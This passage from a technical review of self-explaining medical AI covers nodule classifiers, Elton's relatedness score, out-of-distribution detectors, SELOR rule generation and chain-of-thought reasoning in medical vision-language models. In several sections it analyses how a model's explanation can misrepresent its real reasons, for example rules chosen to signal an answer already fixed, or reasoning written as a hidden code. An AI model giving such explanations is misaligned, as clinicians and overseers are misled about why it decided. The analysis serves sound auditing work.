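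X-Caps predicted malignancy with 69.4% accuracy and DX-Caps with 80.2%. An ordinary capsule network that did not output attributes reached 78.3%. LaLonde and colleagues conclude that X-Caps was too restrictive and that the features a network learns on its own carry more information than the named attributes.

DX-Caps was also much deeper than X-Caps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the diagnosis is connected to the attributes. DX-Caps also predicted the attributes better, with an accuracy of 75.4% for spiculation against 37.8% for X-Caps. A bottleneck that misjudges spiculation as often as X-Caps did will make a poor diagnosis even if spiculation is the right attribute to use. A later version of the paper went back to predicting malignancy from the attributes alone, and reports higher diagnostic accuracy than the previous best explainable system.

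Elton's objection applies fully to DX-Caps. He accepts that the diagnosis and the explanation seem bound to be related because they share early layers, but says nobody has shown that they are. One branch could use shared features that respond to spikes while the other uses those that respond to size. Neither DX-Caps nor Shen's network reports how much each attribute contributed to the diagnosis, and other attributes might matter more. Shen and colleagues name several attributes that their network leaves out, including the nodule's size and location.

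### The relatedness score

Data Skeptic's *Self-Explaining AI*, the notice for a podcast interview with Elton, presents his idea as a model that explains itself in conversation. His paper describes a simpler case, a network that diagnoses nodules and outputs attribute scores beside each diagnosis. The network would also report how closely each attribute is related to the diagnosis, a confidence level for both outputs, and whether the patient falls outside the range of its training cases.

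To measure relatedness, Elton uses mutual information, the same quantity that defines leakage in concept bottlenecks. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects relationships that are not straight lines:

MI(X, Y) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. H(X, Y) is the uncertainty in the pair. If two fair coins always land the same way, each coin has 1 bit of entropy and the pair also has 1 bit, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Elton's paper prints H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y) with its signs reversed, which would give −1 bit.

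The relatedness score looks at the layer where the two branches part. If *L*ᵢ are the units in that layer, D is the diagnosis and *A*ⱼ is one of the attributes, then

R(*A*ⱼ) = Σ MI(*L*ᵢ, D) × MI(*L*ᵢ, *A*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the units. (The reversed signs would cancel here, because each term multiplies two of them.) Suppose one unit shares 0.5 bits with the diagnosis and 0.4 bits with the spiculation score. It adds 0.20 to R for spiculation. A unit that responds to scanner grain might share 0.6 bits with the diagnosis and none with spiculation, and it adds nothing. R is therefore high when the units that are informative about the diagnosis are also informative about the attribute.

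### Two cases where the score misleads

R measures association, but a clinician wants to know whether the diagnosis used the attribute. Two small cases, made up for this report, show how much association and use can differ.

In one, the layer has two units, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. *L*₁ records whether the nodule is large and *L*₂ whether it is spiculated. In this hospital's scans the two always agree. The diagnosis D copies *L*₁, and the spiculation score A copies *L*₂. Because all four quantities are always equal, every mutual information is 1 bit:

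R = 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2

This is the highest value that two such units can produce, although the diagnosis ignores *L*₂ completely. An intervention that switches *L*₂ from 1 to 0 while holding *L*₁ fixed shows this, because it changes the printed spiculation score but not the diagnosis. Switching *L*₁ instead changes only the diagnosis.

The same network would get a different R at another hospital where size and spiculation were independent. There, *L*₁ would be informative only about the diagnosis and *L*₂ only about the attribute, so R would be 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Elton does say that he is measuring mutual information over a dataset, not a flow of information through the network, but a hospital that was told that R is a property of the network could easily miss the difference.

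In the other case, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are independent. The attribute A copies *L*₁, and D is the exclusive-or of *L*₁ and *L*₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two units is 1.

| *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Attribute A | Diagnosis D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only *L*₁ still gives an even chance of guessing D, so MI(*L*₁, D) = 0, and the same holds for *L*₂. R is therefore 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0. Yet switching *L*₁ reverses the diagnosis every time, so an intervention would show a complete dependence that R misses.

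An exact exclusive-or is unlikely in a real network, but weaker versions are plausible. A finding might raise the risk in solid nodules and lower it in non-solid ones, and the two effects could largely cancel when R averages over all patients. R is computed one unit at a time, so it doesn't capture these interactions. In the exclusive-or example, the two units together determine the diagnosis completely and share 1 bit of information with it.

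R also has no natural scale. If the network in the first case had fifty copies of each unit, R would rise from 2 to 100 without changing how the network makes its diagnosis. Elton mentions a version of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1, √(1 − e^(−2MI)), with MI in natural units instead of bits. But he does not use it in R, and even if each term were rescaled this way, the copies would still increase R.

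Intervening on a real layer is harder than switching a bit, because an attribute branch uses a mixture of many units, and changing that mixture can produce a combination that didn't occur in training. A natural test of Shen's network would be to replace the hidden layer of one attribute branch with its average over all patients and measure how much the malignancy scores change. This would test the finished network, whereas a network retrained without the branches could learn to score malignancy another way.

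### Whether anyone has tested it

Elton did not calculate R for any network, and there seems to be no published test of it. Calculating R requires estimating the probabilities in the formula from a limited number of patients, which he calls the main difficulty.

Other researchers have used mutual information for related purposes. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) ranks a language network's internal vectors by their attention weights and estimates how much information the vectors at each rank share with the network's output, to see whether the most informative vector gets the highest weight. This resembles the first factor in R. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) measures the information that an explanation shares with the input and with the prediction target, without using the internal units. These measures have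 the same limitation as R. In the hospital where size and spiculation always agree, the spiculation score shares a full bit with the diagnosis even though the diagnosis was computed without it.

Elton also proposes a simpler check: training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the network's diagnosis branch, the network must be using information other than the attributes. This works as a warning if the separate model is flexible enough and has enough training data to make full use of the attributes.

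Equal accuracy would prove much less, as he acknowledges, because models that work differently can be equally accurate (the Rashomon effect). The risk of being misled by equal accuracy is high for lung nodules. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study that predicted malignancy accurately from radiologists' attribute ratings alone, so a separate model using the attributes might do well even if the network under test ignored them.

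He also mentions using a separate algorithm to derive the explanation automatically, ideally with access to the whole network. That would be a post-hoc method and would need the same checks.

### Confidence in the diagnosis and in the explanation

Elton wants error bars on both the diagnosis and the explanation. Ideally they would come from a Bayesian neural network, which gives each parameter a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. The program runs the network several times on the same scan, switching off a random selection of units each time, and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty.

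Uncertainty estimates can be useful for the diagnosis. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* added an uncertainty estimate to an existing nodule model and separated the most uncertain cases from the rest. The thresholds came from the Danish screening data in the table.

| Nodules | AUC, certain cases | AUC, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Danish screening trial (883, of which 65 malignant) | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) | 0.62 (0.49–0.76) |
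| Hospital patients (374, of which 207 malignant) | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 0.62 (0.50–0.73) |

In both groups, the model was little better than guessing on the cases it marked as uncertain, so a radiologist would do well to disregard its score on them. The thresholds carried over to a second set of patients. The uncertain group contained more nodules that were not fully solid, and larger benign ones.

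Error bars on the explanation are less straightforward, because they could express confidence that the nodule is spiculated or confidence that the diagnosis depended on spiculation. A branched network can estimate the first in the same way it estimates confidence in its diagnosis. But in the hospital where size and spiculation always agree, both outputs could be correct and have high confidence even if the diagnosis didn't depend on spiculation. Estimating the second kind of confidence would require an error bar on how much the diagnosis changes when an intervention changes spiculation.

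LaLonde and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the radiologists' scores for each nodule and train their network to match it, which penalizes confident predictions where the radiologists disagreed. This is sensible given the data, but the resulting confidence is about how radiologists would score the nodule rather than what a biopsy would find.

### A warning light for unfamiliar patients

If networks cannot extrapolate, users need to know when a case would require it. Elton borrows the idea of an "applicability domain", the range of cases in which a model works, from chemists who predict the properties of molecules. One version draws the convex hull of the training cases, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. A new patient outside the hull triggers an alert.

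He says that very high-dimensional data need reducing first, and a calculation shows why. If a layer has 500 independent units and the training set has 1,000 patients, a new patient's value for any one unit has a 999/1001 chance of lying within the range of the training values. The chance that this holds for all 500 units is about 37%, so at least 63% of ordinary patients would fall outside the hull.

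Researchers now study this problem as out-of-distribution detection. Some cases should be easy to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray among photographs of the retina. Images from a new scanner, or of a disease missing from the training data, are harder to detect.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest medical test. It ran 24 detectors on 14 datasets, grouped around three tasks: classifying cells on tissue slides, recognising instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. All the detectors work on an already trained network, and the table shows five of them. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives an unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a familiar one. "Near" cases, such as brain scans showing strokes,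 resemble the training images but differ enough to make the network's answers unreliable. The last column uses an alarm threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass.

| Detector | What it examines | AUC, slides from other scanners | AUC, near cases | Near cases that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Features from many layers | 0.992 | 0.961 | 12% |
| ViM | Late features and outputs | 0.597 | 0.807 | 49% |
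| Residual | Late features | 0.603 | 0.798 | 50% |
| Highest probability | Outputs | 0.534 | 0.532 | 92% |
| Dropout | Outputs | 0.533 | 0.530 | 92% |

Dropout, the low-compute method that Elton suggests for error bars, is barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. Methods that rely on the network's confidence assume that it is lower on unfamiliar images, but sometimes it is higher. When the surgery network predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments in operations on pigs' kidneys. An uncertainty estimate can therefore identify difficult patients of the usual kind and still fail on unusual ones.

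MDSEns looks far better, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its score may be misleading. MDSEns uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it detects a change of scanner or stain very well. Its performance dropped considerably on slides from the same scanner and institution that showed a different type of cell. A hospital would therefore get an alarm when it replaced its scanner, but might not get one when a patient had a disease the network had never seen. MDSEns also uses examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights, and a hospital cannot collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar image in advance.

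The best detectors on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, so a hospital cannot choose one from a general benchmark alone. Medical benchmarks are also hard to compare because they define near and far cases differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) counts a change of imaging method as far, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues count CT scans of the same patients' brains as near.

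Scanner settings alone can also affect a network's answers. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival, separates CT scans by settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current. Differences in these settings systematically shifted the model's outputs. The paper treats this shift as a useful signal for detecting unfamiliar scans, but the shift may also mean that a patient's predicted survival depends partly on the scanner's settings.

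These benchmarks test whether the diagnosis is still reliable, not whether the explanation is. A good alert could help with both. In the hospital where size and spiculation always agree, the training cases are all at (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the spiculation score can harmlessly stand in for size, the real reason for the diagnosis, as long as new patients look the same. The first large, smooth nodule, at (1, 0), gets a diagnosis of cancer and an explanation that reports no spiculation. That point lies outside the convex hull of the training cases, which is the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so Elton's alert would flag it.

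Reducing the dimensions first could keep the detector from flagging the smooth nodule. A common method keeps only the directions in which the training cases vary most. Here that is the line itself, and the nodule falls in the middle of it, so it looks like the training cases. The Residual detector in the table measures how far a case lies off the main directions, so it would catch this nodule, but it missed half of Gutbrod and colleagues' near cases.

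## Networks that generate a formula or rule for each patient

A network that computes its diagnosis and its findings on separate branches can give a diagnosis unrelated to the findings. Some designs prevent this by computing the decision from the explanation, as a points card does. A points card is the same for every patient, but in these designs a complex network generates a new explanation for each one. The explanation is a formula or an if-then rule short enough to check by hand, but the network that generates it is still a black box. Elton names one of these designs, the self-explaining neural network of 2018, as a forerunner of his own proposal.

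### A weighted sum whose weights depend on the patient

The nodule bottleneck described earlier multiplied the spiculation score by 3.0 for every patient. This is too rigid if spikes are a stronger warning in solid nodules than in non-solid ones. The network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* lets the weights vary:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + θₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

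Each *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of a concept, and each θᵢ(*x*) is that concept's weight for this patient. One network computes the values, and another, usually larger, computes the weights from the whole input. For example, the weight for spiculation might be 3.0 for a solid nodule and 0.5 for a non-solid one. For patient records, the concepts can be the recorded measurements.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for the explanation, which is the list of concepts and weights. Explicitness means people can understand it. Faithfulness means the weights reflect how much each concept really mattered. Stability means similar cases get similar explanations.

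The printed terms add up to the score for every patient by construction, as they do in a fixed additive model. An expert can inspect an additive model's curves once for all patients, but in these networks a black box chooses the weights for each patient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints the design is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

Their test of faithfulness sets a concept's weight to zero and compares the drop in the predicted probability with the concept's stated relevance. Removing a term from a sum lowers the total by exactly that term, so the test mostly confirms that the network adds up its terms. It does not show what would happen if the patient's measurement were different, because the network would then compute new weights for all the concepts. For example, a weight of zero for kidney function does not mean that kidney function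 was irrelevant, because it may have changed the weight for age.

### What the stability penalty does

Suppose a network's score is the square of the nodule's diameter in centimetres. For a 3 cm nodule, the score is 9 and the explanation reads "diameter 3 × weight 3". Another 0.1 cm adds 0.61 to the score, rather than the 0.3 a radiologist would expect from the explanation, because the weight also increases with the diameter.

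Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this with a penalty during training:

λ × ‖slope of the score − slope implied by the printed weights‖

The slope is how fast the score changes as the input changes. At 3 cm the real slope is 6, but the printed weight implies a slope of 3, so the penalty is 3λ. In this example, the penalty disappears at every diameter only if the weight is constant, which makes the model a straight line. Raising λ therefore trades flexibility for stability. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one tested. There was also a trade-off on breast cancer data and on scores from the COMPAS risk tool, although some penalty often improved accuracy. With the penalty, two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in recorded race got consistent explanations.

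Where the penalty is close to zero, a weight correctly predicts the effect of a small change. This is a real gain, but many clinical variables are yes-or-no. The slope for "has diabetes" predicts how the network's output would change if that variable rose from 0 to 0.01, but the effect of going from 0 (no diabetes) to 1 (diabetes) may be quite different from what the slope implies.

### An exact formula with nothing in it

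A network can satisfy the guarantee that its terms add up to the score without explaining how the score was reached. For example, its only concept could be a constant, *h*(*x*) = 1, and the weight could be the output *s*(*x*) of any black box. The terms would add up to the score for every patient, but the explanation for a nodule scored 1.45 would be only "1 × 1.45 = 1.45".

The same trick works with concepts that have clinical names. If the nodule's subtlety score is 0.80, the network can give subtlety a weight of 1.8125 and every other attribute a weight of 0. The total is again 1.45, and in the printout all of it comes from how clearly the nodule stands out.

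The penalty discourages the constant concept. A constant has no slope, so the printed formula implies that the score should not change near this patient, and the penalty treats any slope in *s* as an error. However, training applies the penalty only at the training cases, so a network can avoid it by keeping its score flat around each training patient and changing it between them.

It can also move the black-box score from the weight to the concept. Let *h*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) and fix the weight at 1. The slope of the score and the slope implied by the formula are then identical, so the penalty is exactly zero everywhere. The weight never changes either, so the explanation gets a perfect result on the usual measure of stability, the largest value near the patient of

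‖θ(*x*) − θ(*x*′)‖ / ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖

where lower is more stable.

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have the network learn its own concepts. They train it so that another network can reconstruct the image from the concepts, and so that only a few concepts are active at once. The display illustrates each concept with the training images that activate it most. The network could still learn a black-box score as an extra concept, though a radiologist might notice that all its example images were cancers. This can't happen when the concepts are recorded measurements, because the network can't change a blood pressure reading.

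Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that learned concepts can be unstable even when the weights are not. They slightly altered images of handwritten digits without changing the network's answer. An altered 9 still looked like a 9, but its concept values became close to those of a 2, while the weights hardly changed.

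Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares a whole image with 15 stored prototypes. Its weights are fixed after training, so its value on the stability measure is 0, the best possible. For one image of a 2, the distance to the nearest prototype of a 2 was 0.23. After the alteration, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, yet the network still answered "2". The measure did not detect this because it counts only changes in the weights as instability. A large change in the concepts actually improves the result, since it makes the denominator bigger. These alterations are deliberate, like the faint noise that moved the matches of prototype networks, but they show that a network can have a good stability figure and still give an unstable explanation.

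### Survival models for patient records

*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) is the largest medical test of the 2018 design. It applies the design to survival analysis, which predicts how long patients live. The standard Cox model multiplies a baseline death rate by e raised to a weighted sum of the patient's variables, with the same weights for everyone. In CoxSE, a network computes separate weights for each patient, and the recorded variables serve as the concepts.

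They tested it on FLCHAIN, a dataset of 7,874 people collected to study a blood test, and on the records of 458,117 cancer patients from SEER, an American registry. The table gives the C-index, the percentage of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by survival. DeepSurv is a black-box network.

| Model | Weights | FLCHAIN | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | Same for everyone | 78.33 | 80.05 |
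| CoxNAM | One curve per variable | 78.59 | 83.86 |
| CoxSENAM | Each depends on its own variable | 78.51 | 83.85 |
| CoxSE | Each depends on the whole patient | 78.57 | 84.37 |
| DeepSurv | None printed | 78.45 | 84.35 |

CoxSE matches the black box on both datasets. On SEER it beats CoxSENAM by 0.52 points, a significant difference. In CoxSENAM, a variable's weight depends only on that variable, so each term is a curve that an expert could inspect once, as in an additive model. Judging by SEER, a hospital would therefore gain roughly 0.52 points by letting every variable influence every weight, as CoxSE does. On FLCHAIN the gain is negligible.

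Alabdallah and colleagues report that CoxSE's explanations were more stable than those of CoxNAM and those produced for DeepSurv by SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The ordinary Cox model was the most stable, as expected, because its weights are fixed. But tuning produced very small values for λ, 0.00001 on SEER and 0.00004 on FLCHAIN, compared with 0.5 on simulated data where the true relationship was a straight line. These values suggest that a developer who tunes for accuracy may end up with a weak constraint on the explanations. They do not prove that the penalty had no effect, because they depend on the scale of the other terms in training.

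Irrelevant variables are also harder to exclude when each weight depends on all of the patient's variables. In simulations with two useful variables and eight useless ones, Alabdallah and colleagues added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The penalty reduced CoxSENAM's emphasis on the useless variables but had no apparent effect on CoxSE.

Clinical review of such explanations has been limited. *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (2022) predicts outcomes from measurements taken during surgery and marks the variables and time windows that mattered most. One anaesthesiologist reviewed only two cases and found some of the marked windows potentially clinically important, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible. The paper excluded other self-explaining models from this review because their explanations could not be traced back to the original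 clinical data, which is another drawback of learned concepts.

### A rule in place of a formula

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, have the network write a rule instead. Their method, SELOR, replaces the last layer of an existing network with a generator that picks up to four conditions and joins them with "and". It may pick only conditions that are true of the case. The prediction then depends on the rule alone:

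*p*(label | patient) = *p*(label | rule), with the rule chosen from the patient's data

The probability comes from how often the rule held in the training data. An invented table of ten past patients shows the calculation.

| Patient | Spiculated | Over 10 mm | Under 50 years old | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
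| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes | no |
| 9 | no | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

A new patient is 62 and has a spiculated nodule of 14 mm. The generator picks "spiculated and over 10 mm". Patients 1 to 3 satisfy this rule, and all three had cancer. Three patients are too few to justify a risk of 100%, so SELOR pulls the figure towards an even chance:

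(cancers + β) / (patients + 2β)

With β = 1, the risk is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%. In practice, SELOR learns β. It also trains a second network to estimate the counts, because there are far too many possible rules to compute the counts for each one. The displayed risk is therefore an estimate, but a hospital with the training data could recompute the counts for any single rule.

This design guarantees that the rule yields the decision exactly. Two patients with the same rule always get the same risk, whatever else is in their scans. Lee and colleagues included this restriction because otherwise the model could "cheat" by predicting the label directly from the input.

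The tests of SELOR used restaurant reviews, clickbait headlines and census records of income, but no medical data. Across five combinations of dataset and network, SELOR averaged 77.97 on a measure of accuracy suited to rare labels, almost the same as the 77.98 for the unmodified networks. This is surprising for a model that has to decide from four conditions. The way the generator chooses those conditions may partly explain the result.

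### A rule that only signals the answer

If the part of the network that reads the rule is trained together with the generator, the two can develop a code. A generator that has already determined the label writes "left lung" whenever that label is cancer, and the rule-reading part learns that "left lung" means cancer. The rule is true of the patient and yields the decision, but the side of the chest played no part in the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same possibility for systems in which one model describes another's internal state in words and a further model reconstructs the state from the description. The words could become a code that the reconstructing model can decode but no person can read. The paper argues that an explanation must be tested against something it cannot influence.

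SELOR's statistics are such a test. Lee and colleagues first train the network that estimates them and then freeze it, so the generator cannot change what a rule means. If cancers are no more common in the left lung than in the right, "left lung" predicts only the average risk, and the generator cannot use it to signal cancer.

But the generator still chooses which true rule to present. Patients 4 and 5 have the same entries for all three findings, and only patient 4 had cancer. Several rules apply to both:

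| Rule | Past patients | Cancers | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 5 | 4 | 71% |
| Under 50 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| Spiculated and under 50 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The generator takes the whole scan as input. If grain from one hospital's scanner lets it predict that patient 4 has cancer and patient 5 does not, it can output "spiculated" for patient 4 and "under 50" for patient 5. Both predictions are right, both rules are true, and their statistics are correct, but neither explanation includes the grain that led the generator to choose those rules.

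Training rewards this behaviour. SELOR's loss is logarithmic, like RiskSLIM's, and for each of these two patients it is 0.69 with the rule that includes both findings and 0.34 with the rule that points to the right answer. The 71% is also easy to misread, because it describes all spiculated patients in the table, not just those for whom the generator would choose that rule.

Lee and colleagues found that the word "vegas" often appeared in rules for positive restaurant reviews, although it doesn't describe the food. When they barred the generator from using it, the generator sometimes chose related words such as "las" and sometimes more sensible ones such as "worth". For one review with no obvious opinion in it, the prediction became wrong. The rules alone cannot show whether they captured a real tendency for people to write happier reviews in Las Vegas, or whether the network judged the reviews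 by other means and used the word only to encode the result.

Other results in the paper are compatible with both readings. When Lee and colleagues trained SELOR five times with different random starting values, the explanations for a review shared 90.04% of their conditions on average, and 71.27% were identical, which is evidence against arbitrary codes. But generators that first determined the same label would also tend to produce the same rule, since the most convincing rule for that label does not depend on the starting values. Nine people judged 94.4% of SELOR's explanations of reviews to be good reasons for the prediction, compared with 34.4% for the 2018 design. For income, the figures were 90.7% and 46.0%. These figures measure plausibility, and a generator that produces the most convincing rule for an already determined label should also score well.

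SELOR has no stability penalty, and Lee and colleagues say it cannot guarantee similar rules for similar inputs. A penalty could stop a faint change in the scan from switching the rule, but it would not reveal why the generator chose that rule. A more direct remedy would be to also show the clinician the strongest rule for the opposite prediction. For patients 4 and 5, the screen would then show both "spiculated, 71%" and "under 50, 29%", and the clinician could see that the findings conflict. Developers could also restrict the generator to the listed findings, but it could not then tell patients 4 and 5 apart and might lose some accuracy.

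### Empty explanations in recent work

Recent research on empty explanations has focused on graph networks, which process data such as molecules as points joined by connections. Self-explaining versions mark part of the graph as the reason for their answer. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) counts such an explanation as faithful only if it is sufficient, meaning that changing the rest of the graph does not change the answer, and necessary, meaning that changing the marked part does. It proves that for some tasks a trivial explanation, such as a single connection, is not faithful at all. Similarly, if a patient has two findings that are each enough for the diagnosis, an explanation that shows only one of them is sufficient but not necessary, because removing that finding would not change the diagnosis.

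Another check is to feed the explanation back into the model. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) studies graph networks that often mark a different part as the explanation when given only their own explanation as input. Neither paper tests patient records, but developers could adapt both checks to SELOR. They could remove a finding that the rule names, run the whole network again and see whether it reaches the same label through another rule.

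Using one fixed set of rules for everyone also prevents a hidden choice of rule. Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin (2023), in *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making*, extract a set of rules from a trained network that gives exactly the same output as the network for every patient. They applied the method to healthcare data, including two DNA datasets with more than 20,000 variables. *XNNTab* (2025) adds up a network's learned features using fixed weights and describes each feature by a rule of about 2.4 conditions. This gives the reader more to check, since an average decision involved 19 of the 57 features on one dataset, though only 3 on another. A fixed set of rules that used only the three findings in the table would give patients 4 and 5 the same answer and be wrong about one of them.

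## Language models that write out their medical reasoning

SELOR computes its risk estimate from the rule alone, so the rest of the case can affect the estimate only through which rule is chosen. Language models that explain their answers in prose have no such restriction. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can describe a nodule's spikes and still base its answer on something else in the scan, because the scan stays in its input while it writes the answer.

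### Routes from the case to the answer

In the formulas below, *x* is the case (the scan or record together with the question), *r* is the written explanation and *y* is the answer. The formulas adapt the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where *p*(*y* | *x*) means that the model computes *y* from *x*.

| Order of work | Answer | Text |
|---|---|---|
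| Answer, then explanation | *p*(*y* \| *x*) | *p*(*r* \| *x*, *y*) |
| Reasoning, then answer | *p*(*y* \| *x*, *r*) | *p*(*r* \| *x*) |
| Separate model explains | *p*(*y* \| *x*), by a classifier | *p*(*r* \| *x*, *y*), by a text generator |

When a model answers before it explains, the written explanation cannot affect the answer. For example, a model asked whether a nodule is suspicious might write "yes" and then "because its margin is spiculated". The explanation may still be right, since the same network produced both it and the answer.

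Writing the reasoning before the answer, known as chain of thought, creates such a route. The model converts the scan into a series of vectors, places them in one sequence with the words of the question, and adds its own words to the end. It then computes the answer from the whole sequence, including both the scan and the reasoning. Spikes can therefore affect the answer either directly from the scan or through the sentence that mentions them. The formula for this last step is *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), whereas SELOR's is *p*(*y* | *r*), without the input *x*. Some language model designs, described later, also remove *x* from the last step.

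Reasoning written before an answer may not have produced that answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is already settled. For example, a model's answer could be fixed as "yes" while it processes the scan, before it writes the reasoning that leads to "yes". Lanham and colleagues add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning the model does use can be unfaithful in other ways.

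### Chest X-ray classifiers with a separate writer

Most early medical systems that wrote explanations used a separate text generator. For *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (2022), Kayser, Emde and colleagues searched 227,827 radiology reports for sentences in which a radiologist justified a diagnosis, and kept 38,003. In their systems, an image network rates ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive. A text generator then receives the network's image features, its ratings and the name of one diagnosis, and writes a sentence to justify that diagnosis. During training, the generator's errors also adjust the image network, so this training can change what the network detects. On a new X-ray, however, the network completes its ratings before the generator writes anything.

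A clinician scored the sentences for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The best of three systems averaged 2.90. The radiologists' sentences averaged only 3.20, partly because the clinician disagreed with some reports and partly because some sentences referred to earlier scans. These scores measure plausibility, as does an automatic check of whether a generated sentence cites the same evidence as the radiologist's. The systems passed this check 75% to 78% of the time, but most of the radiologists' sentences cite "lung opacity", so a system can do well with vague sentences that mention it.

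Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, object that a generator trained to reproduce radiologists' sentences learns the radiologists' reasons instead of the classifier's. This matters most when the classifier is wrong, because its reasoning then clearly differs from theirs. During WeNLEX's training, another network turns each explanation back into an image, and the classifier processes that image. Training rewards explanations whose images produce similar features in the classifier to those of the original image, and the same rating for the diagnosis. It also makes the text more like a small set of clinicians' explanations, as few as five per diagnosis, to keep it readable.

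This is a stricter requirement than sounding like a radiologist, because the text has to contain something the classifier responds to. But the classifier may have responded to something else in the original X-ray. Suppose it diagnosed pneumonia from the word "portable" in the image, as in Rudin's example. An image generated from the sentence "consolidation in the right lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia" could show a consolidation, and the classifier might diagnose pneumonia from that instead. Comparing the features of the two images would show some difference, but a generator trained to write like clinicians is unlikely to mention the word "portable".

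### Step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy

Researchers adopted chain of thought because it made language models more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic. On questions about medical images, it often makes models less accurate. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models to answer either with a single word or phrase or after reasoning step by step. The table gives the average accuracy over five question sets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PMC-VQA, Path-VQA and OmniMedVQA.

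| Model | Type | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | General | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | General | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Lingshu 7B | Medical | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| Hulu-Med 7B | Medical | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Commercial | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Commercial | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Commercial | 58.4% | 57.0% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set and raised it by 0.08 points in the other. On five non-medical question sets, Qwen3-VL did better with reasoning.

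Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to a "medical perception bottleneck". The model has to describe the image in words before it can reason about it, and medical findings are often subtle. If it describes a faint opacity as "clear lungs", the sentences that follow build on that description. Earlier research they cite suggests that as the text gets longer, the model relies more on its own words and less on the image, so the mistake grows instead of being corrected.

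Their experiments support this explanation. Blurring the images or replacing them with black rectangles reduced accuracy more with reasoning than without it. They also helped the models perceive the SLAKE images by providing the coordinates of a box around the relevant region. This raised Hulu-Med's accuracy by 9.1 points with reasoning and left it almost unchanged without it. When they added a description of the image written by an expert-level model, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% without it. With the description, reasoning also made little difference to the accuracy of InternVL3 and Lingshu, but Hulu-Med was still more than 10 points less accurate with reasoning than without it.

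The descriptions are weaker evidence than the boxes, because a good description may contain the answer and leave the model little to perceive. The two instructions also required different answer formats. A model tuned to give short answers could lose points because of the format alone, which might explain part of Hulu-Med's large drop.

When language models work from text alone, asking them to reason seems neither to reduce nor to improve their accuracy. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such models on four sets of written medical questions and found no improvement.

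For images, a hospital could keep the higher accuracy by asking the model for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, but then the explanation cannot have affected the answer.

### Removing and corrupting the reasoning

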